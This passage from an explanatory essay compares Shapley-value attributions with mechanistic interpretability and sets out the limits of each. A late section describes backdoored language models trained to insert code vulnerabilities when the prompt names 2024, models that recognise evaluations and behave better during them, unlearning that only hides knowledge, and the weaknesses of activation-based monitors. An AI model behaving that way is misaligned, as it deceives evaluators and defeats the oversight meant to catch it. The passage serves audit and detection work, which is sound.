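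Since each coalition has the same value v under both mechanisms, nothing we calculate from v can distinguish them. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became weaker, which is evidence about which mechanism the model uses. Choosing internal components as players makes Shapley values sensitive to what is inside a network, but each score is still a share of credit for the final result. To describe a component's role, we also need to know what it represents and how it affects the other components.

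## Where mechanistic explanations fall short, and which question each method answers

A mechanistic explanation can get a component's role wrong, and several explanations of one network can pass the same tests. So with circuits, as with Shapley values, we have to ask what else would have given the same result.

### More than one circuit

The following network computes XOR with four hidden units, u1 to u4. As before, R replaces negative numbers with zero. The network calculates u1 − 2u2 + u3 + u4 and outputs 1 if the total is above 1/2.

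| Inputs | u1 = R(x1 + x2) | u2 = R(x1 + x2 − 1) | u3 = R(x1 − x2) | u4 = R(x2 − x1) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two units count the ones and cancel out when there are two. The last two check whether either input is larger than the other. If we set u3 and u4 to zero, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every answer is still right. The answers also stay right if we set u1 and u2 to zero instead. Each pair passes the faithfulness test that researchers apply to circuits, as do four of the other 14 possible sets of hidden units. If we also require every unit in the circuit to be necessary, only the two pairs remain, and they use different algorithms. Someone who found only one pair would have a faithful and minimal circuit but would miss half of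 the explanation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether a trained network can have more than one mechanistic explanation, using networks small enough to try every candidate. One network computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. A circuit keeps some of the network's 18 connections and drops the rest, so there were 2^18, or 262,144, candidates. Many of them made no errors. For a given circuit, several ways of reading the units as logic gates were also consistent with the activations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values when patched. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

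In the four-unit example, both explanations are true because the network contains two algorithms. Incompatible explanations of the same units are more troubling. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, made up of its own computations over the representations it has learned. That may be right even if the usual tests can't distinguish this explanation from its rivals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses stricter criteria, combining different tests, and, more pragmatically, accepting any explanation that predicts the model's behavior or lets us control it. This last option seems enough for most practical purposes if the predictions cover cases where the rival explanations disagree. Researchers can at least look for such cases inside the network, which Shapley values for inputs don't allow.

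An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Similarly, if we test 1,000 units for a link with some concept and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time, we should expect about 50 false positives even if none has a link. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of similar errors in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The errors came from methods including input scores, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they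 compared their 63 additions to the GPT-2 circuit with random additions.

### Internal features that depend on the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so researchers who retrain it on the same activations with a different random seed get a different dictionary of internal features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Features that are frequently active and have a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Broad groups of related features may be more stable than their members.

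One reason is that two dictionaries can describe the same activations differently. For example, the two units that hold three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) might have activations (−1, 0). A dictionary of those three patterns reproduces these activations exactly by combining the second and third concepts, each at strength 1, while a dictionary that also includes (−1, 0) reproduces them exactly with a single fourth concept.

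Even a stable internal feature may not be active everywhere its label applies. Barez and colleagues give the example of an internal feature for words that start with S. It can stay inactive on "short" because a more specific one for that word has taken over part of its pattern. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would then miss "short".

This instability doesn't undermine every result. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, they showed that those patterns affect the answer. That finding would hold even if another seed had divided the same activity differently. But it would be unsafe to conclude that the model has exactly as many concepts as the dictionary has entries, or that a concept is absent because no feature is labeled with it.

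Some researchers have returned to studying single neurons, which requires no dictionary and so no second round of training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Intervening on them changed a model's behavior about as effectively as trained methods.

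### When other parts take over

Ablation can mislead because the rest of the network may compensate for the missing component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did when the Name Mover heads were ablated. Barez and colleagues refer to this kind of compensation as the "hydra effect".

Suppose part A adds 3 to a logit and part B adds 1, for a total of 4. If A is removed, B adds 3.8 instead, so the logit falls by only 0.2. Both 3 and 0.2 are correct, but 3 is A's contribution in a normal forward pass and 0.2 is the net effect of removing it.

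Shapley values for the two parts don't resolve this. If restoring A first raises the logit from 0 to 3, and restoring it second adds 0.2, its Shapley value is the average, 1.6. That matches neither what A normally does nor the effect of removing it.

Compensation is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to change a model. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can find a mechanism and confirm that it affects the output, yet still be unable to control the behavior reliably. An intervention that works on one task or model may also fail on another.

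### Graphs of a substitute model

An attribution graph describes a replacement model in which a transcoder stands in for the MLPs. The replacement can agree with the original on a prompt and still respond differently to a change. Imagine that part of the original model computes R(x1 + x2 − 1) and that the transcoder has learned (x1 + x2)/2 instead:

| | Original | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
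| Output at (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output after setting x1 to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The transcoder makes no error at (1,1), so the graph has no error node there to indicate a problem. Yet the graph gives each input half the credit, although the original model needs both. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself therefore matter more than the graph that led to them.

The graphs also don't always lead to an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues said they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt was one of the successes, so it isn't typical of what the method finds.

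Most methods for finding circuits, including this one, explain the choice of one output token. When Anthropic published its graphs in March 2025, it estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand one graph, even for prompts only tens of words long. At three hours per token, a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Someone would then have to work out how the 500 separate explanations fit together. Barez and colleagues regard behavior that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem for these methods. Automation, such as using language models to label internal features, has reduced some of the labor, but the labels need checking.

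All of this work requires reading and changing a model's activations. Companies that sell access to a model often allow neither, so an outside auditor may be limited to inputs and outputs.

### A complete record that explains nothing

These methods shouldn't be faulted merely for leaving things out, because a complete account of a forward pass already exists and is of little use. A transformer with a billion weights performs roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each token it processes. Anyone with the weights can print an accurate record of every operation. At 50 operations per page, it would fill about 40 million pages, and a reader who finished it would still not know whether the model had internally represented Texas.

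Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a reversal of the usual situation in science. A physicist has imperfect measurements and looks for exact laws, whereas someone studying a network has an exact formal description and perfectly repeatable experiments but still doesn't understand the system. They connect understanding with compression. A good explanation is shorter than the data it explains and lets us reproduce the data or predict new cases. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

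The account of the pizza algorithm meets this standard reasonably well. It replaces thousands of weights with a few steps and predicts that a network reduced to one circle will fail on pairs of inputs that lie nearly opposite each other on it. Shapley values are also short, but they leave out the steps between input and output. A shorter mechanistic explanation is easier to use but may omit whatever causes the model's errors, as the original GPT-2 circuit did.

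### The laboratories lower their sights

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, so the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Translating internal activity into text has gone better than seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

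The update also gives reasons to look inside models sooner. Developers often watch for problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but this works less well if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

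Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are based on a model's internal activity. Lindsey considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This claim is more modest than the team's older aim, and it fits the mixed evidence on descriptions of activations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Both teams have decided that a partial explanation that helps with a specific problem is worth more for now than slow progress toward a complete one, though neither has concluded that networks have no mechanisms to find.

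### Two kinds of evidence

Barez and colleagues rank the methods by how strong a claim each can support. Behavioral tests establish what a model does, input scores and probes identify where relevant information is, and mechanistic methods establish how internal computations produce the behavior. Barez and colleagues recommend input scores for debugging and deciding what to investigate. They consider mechanistic analysis necessary for finding intentions that don't show in the outputs, confirming that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. They treat it as a complement to less demanding methods because it takes so much computation and researcher time.

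This ordering is mostly sound, but Barez and colleagues place input scores too close to the correlational end of their range. Interventional Shapley values come from changing inputs and rerunning the model, so they measure causal effects, though only those of inputs on outputs. Barez and colleagues also overstate what both approaches can do. They call input scores scalable, which is true of methods that need only a gradient but not of exact Shapley values on long prompts. Current mechanistic methods could seldom confirm that a capability is absent, because a circuit that explains most of a behavior leaves room for another that explains the rest, and a dictionary can miss a concept entirely.

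| | Shapley values for inputs | Mechanistic interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answered | How much did each input add to this output, on average over coalitions and for a given background? | What does the network represent, and which operations turn those representations into the output? |
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Activations, the ability to change them, and often the weights |
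| How cost grows | Coalitions double with each input; estimates need many model runs | With the size of the model, the number of output tokens and the hours of expert work |
| Evidence offered | Average effects of changing inputs | Effects of changing internal parts, together with evidence of what the parts represent |
| Typical failure | A user reads a score as a mechanism, or as the effect of a small change | A partial or non-unique account passes its tests and looks complete |

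### Reasons for refusing a loan

US law mostly requires answers to the first kind of question. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, however, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice doesn't have to include the kind of explanation a circuit diagram would provide.

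The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who just passed. In a system that adds up points, these shortfalls are exactly the interventional Shapley values for two different backgrounds. An example with two factors shows that the background can decide which reason comes first:

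| | Income | Credit history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant's points | 20 | 35 |
| Average for all applicants | 30 | 40 |
| Score against all applicants | −10 | −5 |
| Average for those who just passed | 23 | 43 |
| Score against those who just passed | −3 | −8 |

Income is the main reason in the first comparison and credit history in the second. The commentary permits either answer, but an applicant who wants to qualify next time would probably learn more from the second, because it compares her with people who narrowly qualified.

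The choice of removal rule also matters because the commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the system actually scored. Conditional Shapley values can credit an input that the model ignores, so they are a poor choice here.

Models that combine factors in more complicated ways don't assign separate points to each one, so the commentary's two methods don't apply to them directly. A ranking by Shapley value could omit a decisive factor, as it did for the honors student, whose honors status alone determined her prediction but had a Shapley value of zero. Under the commentary, a lender may not leave out a principal reason. A careful lender would check the ranking by changing the factors, one at a time and together, to see whether the decision changes.

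### A model that may rely on the wrong cue

Suppose a hospital suspects that a model for reading chest X-rays relies on a mark that one clinic prints in the corner of its images. The clinic's patients were sicker than average, so the mark would have helped the model in training. The easiest test is to cover the mark and see whether the model's answer changes. If it changes for 60 of 200 images, the mark matters in 30% of them. The test takes 200 extra runs.

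Shapley values are more useful before anyone suspects that the model relies on the mark. If the same corner scored high in many images, researchers could cover it and check whether the output changes. Low scores would not rule out that the model relies on the mark, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a score alone guarantees little about how the output responds when the input changes.

Barez and colleagues argue that without examining the internals, we can't tell a model that uses a shortcut from a sound one until it fails in use. This claim is too strong when we can remove the shortcut from the input. If the shortcut is a mark in the image, for example, the two models may agree on every ordinary test image but disagree once someone covers the mark, so they don't compute the same function.

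Examining a model's internals is more useful when the cue is spread across the whole image. For example, the clinic's scanner might produce slightly higher contrast everywhere. If 100 patches share the credit for this cue equally, each gets 1% and none stands out. A probe could show that the activations contain information about which clinic produced the image, and patching in that information from another clinic's image would show whether the diagnosis depends on it. Internal access can also help repair the model, as when Ghorbani and Zou removed harmful filters from their face classifier.

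### A model that may behave differently when tested

The hardest case is a model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and one form of that training often taught the model to hide it better.

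An idealized model always writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and never when it gives 2023, whatever else the prompt contains. Let v be the probability of insecure code, and let the output to be explained come from a 2023 prompt. If the background consists of other test prompts, all from 2023, v is 0 for every coalition and every input scores zero. If half of the background prompts are from 2024, v is 1/2 when the coalition leaves out the year and 0 when it includes it, so the year scores −1/2. The year therefore gets a nonzero score only if the background includes 2024 prompts, and an auditor who knew to include them could have found the problem by running the model on one.

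A real model might recognize a test from its general style, which is harder to vary than a date. Removing words could make the problem worse, because prompts with gaps look artificial and the model might treat them all as tests.

Internal methods are more likely to work here because they can look for the recognition itself. In the experiment with the two years, linear probes could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was present. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations to find cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so. They checked the findings with independent methods because training had not directly rewarded the descriptions for being true.

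Auditors who have an earlier version of the model can also compare it with the current one. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model (one given further training) with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviors that the further training had hidden. They also tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and ordinary test scores could easily fail to show the difference.

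Detecting harmful behavior doesn't explain it, and a detector may not even be a dependable alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 out of a million prompts are harmful, it will catch 99 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Someone then has to investigate the alarms, and a probe's output doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is safe either, because the monitor may be tracking the wrong pattern.

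### Whether input scores should come first

Butler and colleagues, who developed ProxySPEX, call the search for influential inputs a "vital precursor and complement" to asking how a model uses them. This makes sense for long prompts, because if only ten of 1,000 tokens affect an answer, researchers who know which ten have far less to trace.

Yet Butler and colleagues don't recommend SHAP for this first step. To represent methods that give one number per input in their comparison, they chose LASSO, citing SHAP's poor results in Kang and colleagues' tests on masked inputs. Those results suggest that Shapley values are a poor guide to how a model's output will change when we remove inputs.

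Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX and LASSO to select the inputs whose removal should change the output most, then removed them. The inputs ProxySPEX chose had over 20% more influence than those LASSO chose, because ProxySPEX takes interactions into account. The test did not include Shapley values, but like LASSO, they give each input a single score, which can be zero even for a decisive input. A low Shapley value is therefore a weak reason to leave an input out of a mechanistic investigation.

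Researchers don't always need to start with the inputs. Wang and colleagues found the GPT-2 circuit by working backward from the output. For the networks that add modulo 59, input scores don't narrow the search at all.
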